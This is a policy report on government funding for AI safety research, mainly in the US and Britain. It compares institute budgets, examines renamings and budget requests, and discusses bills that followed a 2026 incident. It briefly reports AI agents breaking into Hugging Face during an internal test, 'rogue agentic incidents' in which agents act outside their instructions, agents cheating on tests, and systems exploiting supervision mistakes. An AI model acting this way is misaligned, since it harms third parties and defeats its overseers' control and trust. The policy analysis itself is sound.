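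The 2016 US National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan had seven strategies, including one to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. It called for research on explaining what AI systems do, checking that they work as intended and protecting them from attack. It also mentioned the long-term problem of keeping the goals of very capable systems in line with human values. Some safety research already existed, but American AI policy had not made it an aim alongside capability. The plan did not specify funding for any of this work.

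Officials began funding AI safety research without an accident to prompt them. They expected AI to spread into cars, hospitals and courts, and thought the public would need reasons to trust it. As in the genome project, the people who wanted the research raised the awkward questions early, but they did not reserve a fixed percentage of the budget for those questions, as the genome project had.

China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. President Trump's executive order of February 2019 accordingly presented AI research as a way to maintain American leadership, and it also asked agencies to foster public trust. The strategic plan, revised that June, kept its safety strategy. The fiscal 2020 budget request included about $970 million for civil AI research.

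The military had a similar concern. DARPA (2018) divided the history of AI into three waves: programs that follow handwritten rules, programs that recognise patterns, and an emerging kind that could explain its reasoning. In September 2018 it announced more than $2 billion over several years for new and existing AI programmes. A system that can explain itself is safer in some respects, but it is also more useful to an officer deciding whether to act on its advice. Whether this research counts as safety or capability research therefore depends on who describes it.

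The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, though most of its provisions concerned civil agencies. One of its stated purposes was for the United States to lead the world in "trustworthy" AI. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. For fiscal 2021 it authorised $868 million for AI at the National Science Foundation, $200 million at the Department of Energy and $64 million at NIST. NIST's share was less than 6% of that total, and it covered various standards and measurement work as well as risk.

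The act emphasized leadership because of rivalry with China, and used the word "trustworthy" to win public consent. The word committed agencies to little. In August 2020 the National Science Foundation and the agriculture department had announced seven AI research institutes, with $140 million in funding over five years. Only one had "trustworthy" in its title, and it worked on weather, climate and coastal oceans.

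## How much public money goes to AI safety research

Governments named safety as an aim of AI research several years before they gave it separate budgets. Since 2023 a handful of them have run institutes that mainly study the dangers of advanced AI, but the institutes' budgets are small. Britain's has about £60 million a year, and the American one has had $10 million. By comparison, the White House pledged $5 billion in July 2026 for the use of AI in science.

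### What the totals include

Governments use "AI safety" and "AI security" for at least four activities, and often add them together. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems act as people intend. Testers measure what a finished system can do, such as whether it would help somebody make a nerve agent. Security specialists protect AI systems from theft and sabotage, and protect people from attackers who use AI. Standards bodies write guidelines for all of this. Only some of this work is research. For example, inventing a good test is research, but running the same test on another model is closer to inspection.

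Public money labelled as AI security can pay for work that is not AI safety research. In October 2026 the British government announced AI security funding that *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association techUK, puts at more than £415 million. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), £165 million of this is for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The biosecurity money will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, for disease surveillance and for medical countermeasures. Developing a vaccine is medical research, even though AI could well help somebody make the germ it protects against.

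Only UK AISI's part, 29% of the total, clearly funds research on AI systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a unit that will investigate "rogue agentic incidents", meaning cases in which AI agents act outside their instructions. That work sounds closer to accident investigation than to research.

### From Bletchley to "super intelligence"

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the new general-purpose AI models. The taskforce was meant to build Britain's own capability and make the models safe, but by the autumn it was working mainly on risks. In November Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models might cause serious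 harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the US government announced its own institute at the same time, although no accident had prompted either government. The US government put its institute in NIST, the measurement laboratory.

The American institute had little money from the start. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, puts its initial budget at $10 million in March 2024. That August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later tested one of Anthropic's models with its British counterpart.

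Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyber-attacks rather than on bias or free speech. Yet that summer it broadened its research by launching the Alignment Project, a grant fund for work on making AI systems act as intended. It still describes its work as testing leading systems, informing governments about risks and researching solutions.

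In the United States the word nearly survived. In May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Within days the government had settled on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and gave CAISI six tasks. It was to:

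- help write guidelines and voluntary standards for security
- test companies' systems for dangers such as help with chemical weapons
- compare American and foreign systems
- look for hidden vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems
- coordinate with other agencies
- guard American technology against foreign regulation

The first two overlap heavily with safety research, the last is unrelated to it, and several of the others serve commercial or military competition.

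The second renaming changed much less. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* adds that the order does not require changes to existing contracts or grants.

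The centre's stated priorities had already moved toward commerce. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting it abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Some of the centre's work, such as a study of AI agents that cheat on their tests, still fits the definition of safety research. But in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

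### The safety programmes

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years. The 2026 amount could be lower, because the official explanation of the appropriation, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, allows "up to" $10 million. The money comes out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's work on AI, a figure that members of Congress repeat in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

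For fiscal 2027 the president has asked for much more. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give a rise from $11 million to $28 million, while the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) makes the new total $27 million. (An adjustment of $0.9 million probably explains the gap, since NIST seems to include it both in the starting level and in the increase.) About $11 million of the new money would pay for testing American and foreign systems, and $5 million for published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". The same request would cut NIST's quantum work by $28 million and its biotechnology work by $19 million. This could be a genuine transfer toward AI testing, though of $17 million at most, and Congress has yet to finish the budget. (Some members want to give the centre more still.)

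Britain publishes a longer plan, which runs to 2029/30. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), allocated UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that, to "maintain current operations". The extra £120 million came a year later, and HM Treasury does not say over what period. If the institute receives it evenly over the last three years of the plan, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

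The Alignment Project has over £27 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It made its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities also contributed. The public share is therefore at most about £21.4 million, and probably much less.

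| Programme | Amount | Period | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025/26 to 2029/30 | Understand the risks of advanced AI and find solutions | DSIT |
| UK AISI, extra money | £120 million | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly private | From 2025 | AI systems that act as intended | DSIT |
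| Safeguarded AI (Britain) | £59 million | Several years from 2024 | Mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe | ARIA |
| US centre | $10 million a year | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | Testing, standards and American competitiveness | FedScoop |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | About $11 million, partly private | First grants, 2023 | Learning systems that stay safe in use | NSF |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI | Canadian government |
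| EU AI Office, safety contracts | About €9 million | Tendered in 2025 | Help in assessing general-purpose models | European Commission |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50 million | From 2022 | Trustworthy digital technology, including AI | Singapore's government |

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds risky research. Its Safeguarded AI programme supports mathematicians and computer scientists who want to prove that a system will stay within set limits, much as engineers check aircraft software. ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main research funder, both contribute to the Alignment Project, so adding up the British rows would count some money twice. Singapore's centre became the country's AI safety institute in 2024, but its budget also covers other subjects, such as privacy.

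Several likely funders are missing or mostly missing from the figures for public AI safety funding. DARPA pays for research on protecting AI from deceptive inputs and on predicting when a military system will fail, but it publishes no total for safety. Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024 inside an existing government agency and borrowed staff from several others, which makes the institute's research spending hard to isolate. Chinese universities and state laboratories also work on AI safety, and several of them formed a joint association in 2025, but their public funding has no official total.

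ARIA, UK AISI, the US centre and the Canadian institute together spend just under $120 million a year, assuming ARIA spends its £59 million over about four years. Britain accounts for about $100 million of that. The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which matches DSIT's figures at the late October 2026 exchange rate.

### Money for making and using AI

The largest recent American pledge is the Genesis Mission, a plan to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. President Trump announced it in November 2025 without a defined budget. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for projects in fields such as nuclear energy, manufacturing and biotechnology (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The larger grants are worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, so two $15 million grants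 would equal the US centre's funding over the same period.

The $5 billion pledge followed in July. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Much of the $5 billion may therefore be existing agency money, either moved from other work or relabelled. The NSF had already listed AI-driven laboratories and large scientific datasets under Genesis in its April budget request. NIST joined in August, with two AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

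Most of Genesis uses AI to study other subjects, such as materials or fusion. Some of it should still count as capability research, because scientists will have to build new models and automated laboratories for this work. The president's 2027 budget also proposes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to the newsletter *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*. Yet the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* would cut the total budget of the department's science office by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion.

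The NSF, which funds much of the basic research behind AI, faces a far deeper cut. Reports of the cut's size differ because they start from different figures. ITIF's *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* describes a 54% cut from about $7.2 billion to $3.9 billion, but a fall between those amounts would be 46%. The House Science Committee puts the 2027 request at $4.0 billion, $4.8 billion below what Congress enacted for 2026. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives the exact request as $3.963 billion, plus $900 million in a separate kind of funding to build an Antarctic ship.

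| What the comparison covers | 2026 | 2027 request | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSF's ordinary budget | $8.8 billion | $4.0 billion | 55% |
| The same, with the Antarctic ship | $8.8 billion | $4.9 billion | 45% |
| ITIF's two amounts | $7.2 billion | $3.9 billion | 46% |

The first row is the right one to use for research because the ship is a single purchase. ITIF's $7.2 billion is probably the foundation's main research account in 2026, which excludes education and large facilities. Its $3.9 billion covers almost everything, so its 54% is about right even though the dollar amounts beside it are not. The president has only requested the cut, and Congress refused a similar request for 2026.

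AI would receive $655 million, or about a sixth of the NSF's smaller budget. The budget request describes this research as a way to strengthen American leadership and make AI more useful in industry and science. It gives no figure for safety research.

Military budgets are larger and even harder to break down. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI, most of it for drones. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave one company a task order worth $821 million to connect its data systems, about 82 times the US centre's recent annual funding. Neither sum is mainly for research, let alone AI research, and the drone money would go largely on hardware.

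In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, Greenberg reports for the technology site Digit. The government has also promised about £1 billion for public computing capacity, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, and up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies. UKRI's total includes work it does for the science ministry, so it may overlap with the computing money.

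### Ratios

The table sets identifiable safety money against public money for making or using AI.

| Safety money | Other AI money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, 2027 request: $27 million | NSF research on AI, 2027 request: $655 million | 1 to 24 |
| All of NIST's AI work, 2027 request: $73 million | The same $655 million | 1 to 9 |
| US centre, 2026: $10 million | Genesis Mission, if spread over five years: $1 billion a year | 1 to 100 |
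| UK AISI, four years from 2026: £240 million | UKRI funding for AI over four years: £1.6 billion | 1 to 7 |
| UK AISI with the extra £120 million, if spent by 2030 | The same £1.6 billion | 1 to 4 |
| Canadian institute: C$50 million | The rest of Canada's 2024 package for AI: C$2.35 billion | 1 to 47 |

These ratios are rough and depend heavily on what is counted. Counting all of NIST's AI work as safety cuts the American gap by almost two-thirds, but some of that work, such as measuring accuracy, mostly helps to sell AI. The Genesis ratio depends on a guess about how long the $5 billion will last, and would be 1 to 500 if the government spent it all in one year. Much of the money on the right-hand side goes on computers, which safety researchers can use too.

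The grants nobody has sorted could change these estimates the most. If 5% of the NSF's AI money, about $33 million, paid for safety research, counting it with the US centre's $27 million instead of on the other side would change the first ratio from 1 in 24 to about 1 in 10. Some of those grants would be hard to classify even after reading them all, because they serve both aims, as DARPA's work on explainable AI does.

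The British and Canadian differences are too large for such problems to explain fully. UK AISI's original £240 million was 12% of the £2 billion the government set aside for its AI plan, according to figures in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Canada gave its institute about 2% of its package, a smaller share than American nanotechnology programmes gave to risk research even in 2005.

These figures exclude company spending. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. That is about 100 times what the British, American and Canadian bodies spend on safety in a year, though Anthropic's expenses include its safety research.

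## What would move public AI money toward safety

The explanations of earlier shifts in research money imply different futures for AI safety funding, and events in 2026 first tested them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Congress was then working on the fiscal 2027 budget, and a House committee had just debated how much to give CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models. In November, the centre's budget was still $10 million a year.

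### What the explanations predict

In 2025 the US government took "safety" out of the centre's name and gave it commercial tasks. The centre's budget stayed flat, and for 2027 the president asked for more than twice as much. If doctrine moved money, safety budgets would follow the official reason for funding AI, and the centre's budget would have fallen. Only the justification changed to match the doctrine, with Gates and Szakal presenting the increase as serving "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

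Rivalry with China will probably first raise spending on military and commercial AI. Safety research would then gain funding only where it helps with defence or sales, for example by testing whether a model assists with biological weapons or by reassuring foreign buyers. Alignment research serves neither purpose well, at least until unreliable systems cause military defeats or drive away customers.

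On the budget-control view, funding for the centre will be delayed, because the House Science Committee can authorise the money but not appropriate it, and an unrelated dispute can hold up the appropriation.

Kingdon's theory predicts that after an accident, proposals already written will quickly gain support. A rival account, based on Three Mile Island and thalidomide, predicts audits and reporting rules but little lasting research money. The genome project suggests a third route, in which people who want a technology fund research on its risks because they need someone else's consent.

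### The US centre's budget in 2026

On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the centre a basis in law, rename it again and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than the $28 million the president had requested for 2027.

The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, said the sum was too small. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

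OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a hearing the next day that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports. He said people who can test these models earn much more in private companies. Obernolte again put the real need at about $100 million.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Amount for the centre | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
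| January | Spending deal for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriation |
| 16 June | NIST presents the 2027 request | $28 million | Request |
| 25 June | Committee approves H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Proposed authorisation |
| 25 June | Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| 21 July | OpenAI's disclosure | | |
| 22 July | Kratsios's testimony | "More resources" | Statement |
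| After the November elections | Press report on the bill | $100 million a year, 2027–29 | Proposed authorisation |

The last row comes from *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to entrench weak regulation of AI"), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The article gives no bill number, so the sum could come from a revised H.R. 9363 or from a larger package that absorbed it. If the report is right, the proposed total has grown from $120 million over six years to $300 million over three.

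This fits Kingdon's account of proposals quite well. The $100 million figure dated from 26 days before OpenAI's disclosure, and the attack gave its supporters a better argument. But the administration had also asked for more money before the attack, so Kratsios's answer was hardly a change of policy.

The attack had much less effect on appropriations. The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, more than two months before the disclosure (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, down from $844 million in 2026. Unless Congress adds money, a larger budget for the centre would have to come out of other laboratory work.

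The Senate's version came later, in a draft dated 12 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026), and could have responded to the attack. The Republican summary, the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NIST $1.1 billion and the NSF $8.8 billion, well above the president's requests for both. It doesn't mention the centre, though a programme that small might appear only in the detailed tables. The committee's accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies AI research at NIST and the NSF as a way to enhance American competitiveness, a reason it might have given before the attack too.

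Neither version was law by early December. The government was running until 11 December on a stopgap law, which generally continues the previous year's funding. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, describes negotiations deadlocked over defence totals and the war in Iran, with the parties hundreds of billions of dollars apart. Congress can make exceptions in a stopgap. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that the White House wanted the next stopgap to include exceptions for items such as munitions, missile defence and a battleship.

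Britain acted faster. In October its government announced extra money, including some for investigating "rogue agentic incidents", which suggests ministers had the summer's events in mind. As with Rothschild's reform, the cabinet could decide this without first settling everything else. Both countries had heard the same news, so Britain's faster response is good evidence for the budget-control view, although Britain had also spent more on AI safety before the attack.

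The attack may not have been the main cause of alarm, either. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) traces several of the efforts in Congress to the week in September when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the companies' products. Similarly, in the emergency-cooling dispute of the early 1970s, experts' doubts did more for reactor research than any accident had.

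### Bills that regulate and bills that fund research

Most of the bills that gained attention after July would regulate companies or give the government new powers over them. The list below draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and the coverage of the June committee vote.

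| Bill or proposal | What it would do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Authorise money for the US centre | Funds testing and research |
| National AI Research Resource bill | Give academics shared computers and data | Supports AI research of all kinds |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have NIST develop ways to find and control AI agents | Research and standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Set up model testing led by NIST | Testing |
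| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Testing |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require outside audits and incident reports | Regulates |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Let the government order a slowdown or shutdown | Regulates |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban the most capable systems and pause advanced development | Regulates |

The research bills and the FRONTIER Act began as one 269-page draft, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up. The Science Committee approved eleven pieces over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

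The original draft could have been the basis for a bargain. Companies would have gained protection from many state laws on how they develop AI, and supporters of safety would have gained federal rules and a permanent testing centre. Obernolte hoped to recombine these provisions for a vote in December. But by November Trahan wanted to keep any state law stricter than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might go ahead without him.

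The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a bill can be a poor fit for the accident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day, twice the US centre's annual budget. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

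Regulation could still create work for researchers. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). For example, a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake made along the way. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would need better tests, which researchers would have to develop. If companies paid for that work, as drug companies pay for clinical trials, it would not appear in the public research budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own research office, is a more promising model for public research.

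### The argument from China

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that President Trump also described AI as a contest that America must not lose.

Supporters of AI testing also cite competition with China. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* says the 2026 spending deal directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI. The 2027 budget request includes plans to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyze the most advanced Chinese models.

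These positions are easy to combine because testing costs little and, while it is voluntary, does not slow American companies much. A binding rule might slow them more. The China argument can therefore support safety research until the results would require a company to delay a product, which is when they would matter most.

Some of the work will be useful for safety whatever its official purpose. A good test of whether a Chinese model helps people make a nerve agent should also work on an American one. But comparing how quickly two countries' models are improving is little help in working out how to control them.

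The rivalry's effect on spending is clearer in military budgets. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of a separate $350 billion defence package. That is about 1,600 times its request for the centre. Much of the $46 billion would presumably buy buildings and computers rather than research, and the package had stalled by early December, but the administration clearly gave AI for defence a higher priority than the centre.

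So far, rivalry with China has mostly made American politicians want to spend more on competing with it. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, instead plans a bill that would let American companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures and ways to verify them. The Moscow science centre of the 1990s is a precedent, when cooperation was seen as a form of defence because people feared what unemployed weapons scientists might do.

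### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If control of the budget matters most, the election should affect safety funding more than the attack did.

Congress could move public AI money toward safety soon. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants another stopgap funding bill to run into early 2027 so that the new majority can help write the rest of the 2027 budget. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can still veto them.

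The centre's funding was also less partisan than most issues in 2026. A Republican proposed the $100 million, and Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. A change of majority matters less when both parties already agree, though it may help get the bill onto the floor.

The Democrats' own plans lean toward investigations and rules, neither of which requires a larger research budget. Lau and colleagues list promised inquiries into chip exports and companies' safety incidents, and Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help investigate malfunctions.

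Voters may have created a need for public consent like the one that led to the genome project's ethics programme. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which AI companies need. But many of the complaints are about electricity, water and pollution, so a company could probably win more local support by paying for a power line than by funding alignment research.

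### The case for a fixed share

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors made the best-known proposal for a set-aside in AI. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, they asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

They argued that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Greater capability would not solve all the open safety problems and might make some harder. For example, a more capable system could get better at exploiting mistakes in how people supervise it. Because safety research takes time, they argued that funders should pay for it before the systems arrive.

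A percentage also helps politically because, as in the genome project, supporters do not need a new campaign each year. The choice of fraction is a judgement, however, since the technical problems do not imply a third rather than a fifth or a half.

The table applies two percentages to the largest public programmes with usable figures. It counts all funding for the two national testing bodies as safety funding. The American row combines the 2027 requests for the centre and for NSF research on AI. The British row covers four years and is based on the assumption that the institute will spend its extra £120 million by 2030.

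| | Total counted | Safety now | At 5% | At one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $683 million | $28 million (4%) | $34 million | $228 million |
| Britain | £1,960 million | £360 million (18%) | £98 million | £653 million |

Britain could reach a third without doubling its safety funding, but the United States would have to multiply its request by more than eight.

How difficult this would be depends on where the money came from. If the American total stayed fixed, other AI research would lose $200 million, and governments have rarely made transfers of that kind. If Congress protected the other research, safety would need about $328 million, because it would have to equal half of the NSF's $655 million. This would cost the Treasury more but provoke less opposition.

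A large fixed share also encourages agencies to relabel old work as safety research, which is cheaper than funding new work. If AI agencies reported spending a third of their funds on safety, but only about a third of that survived a strict review, as in nanotechnology, the true share would be about 11%. Raising the share gradually would help, and so would a rule like the genome programme's, which let the share drop in years with too few good proposals.

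### Four objections

Some critics say that safety research makes AI more capable, so a set-aside could speed up AI development. This has happened with a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described in 2017. They developed it partly as safety research, and it later helped to turn language models into ChatGPT. Richard Ren and colleagues also found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety tests rise with general ability. The objection is a good reason to choose projects carefully. A funder could favour problems that do not improve as models grow, and work such as dangerous-capability testing, which adds little to what a model can do. The objection is a weaker reason to leave the money in capability research, which is meant to make AI more capable.

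Companies also spend far more than governments. The $228 million in the table is about 2% of one AI company's annual expenses. Bengio and his co-authors asked companies for a third too, but a government can't achieve that by changing its own budget. Public money has the most value where firms have little reason to spend. A company can profit from a more reliable chatbot, but it can't charge everyone it protects by preventing an attack. A public tester can also publish results that would embarrass the company, if it is allowed to.

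Access is the more serious problem. Outside researchers often cannot examine the newest models, and companies can limit what evaluators see or stop working with them. Obernolte also worries that advanced research will move out of public view as computing costs rise, and his research-resource bill would provide academics with shared computers. Those would help academics study openly released models, but not inspect an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act's audits might allow such inspection, but only by licensed auditors, not university laboratories. Without a right of access, a large research budget would probably fund a lot of work on older models.

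The last objection, which Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice made to the Associated Press, is that treating model safety as national security invites secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Others in the same article think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both views may be right. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for defeating a model's protection against weapons misuse, but few to hide a method for making an agent follow instructions. The security label alone does not require secrecy, since Britain's institute also has "security" in its name and runs an international grant fund for alignment research.

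### What later budgets could refute

The evidence suggests that an alarm can multiply proposals within a few months, but funding depends on who controls the next spending law and whether anyone needs to make a deal. Later budgets could prove this wrong. To check most of it, agencies would have to report AI safety research separately, as they did for research on nanotechnology risks. The thresholds below are judgements, but setting them now makes it harder to explain away results that contradict these claims.

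| Expectation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The 2026 alarm adds little to the US centre's budget in its first year | Congress provides $50 million or more for fiscal 2027 |
| Congress authorises much more than it provides | The centre receives at least 80% of its authorised money in each of the first two years |
| Rivalry with China pays for testing rather than alignment | A US agency starts an alignment programme of at least $25 million a year and justifies it mainly by competition with China |
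| The new majority produces rules before research money | Public safety research doubles in the fiscal 2028 budget while no major AI safety law passes |
| Safety research grows through new money | An agency cuts capability research and gives most of the savings to safety |
| A large fixed share leads to relabelling | Congress sets one, and independent reviewers accept at least 80% of the money as safety research |

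The first threshold, $50 million, is nearly twice the $28 million the president requested before the attack. If the centre receives $28 million or less for 2027, the alarm will not have raised its funding above the administration's earlier plan. A sum between $28 million and $50 million would show some effect, but one year of higher funding would not be a reorientation. The increase would have to last, after inflation, until at least 2030, preferably through a year without a new incident.

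The most likely American route to such a lasting increase is the bargain in the June draft, which gives companies one set of national rules and the centre a secure budget. Two outcomes would count against this. Congress could override state laws without giving the centre more money, which would show that companies did not need to offer funding in exchange. Or Congress could give the centre close to $100 million a year and leave state laws alone, which would show that the alarm or the new majority was enough to secure the money.
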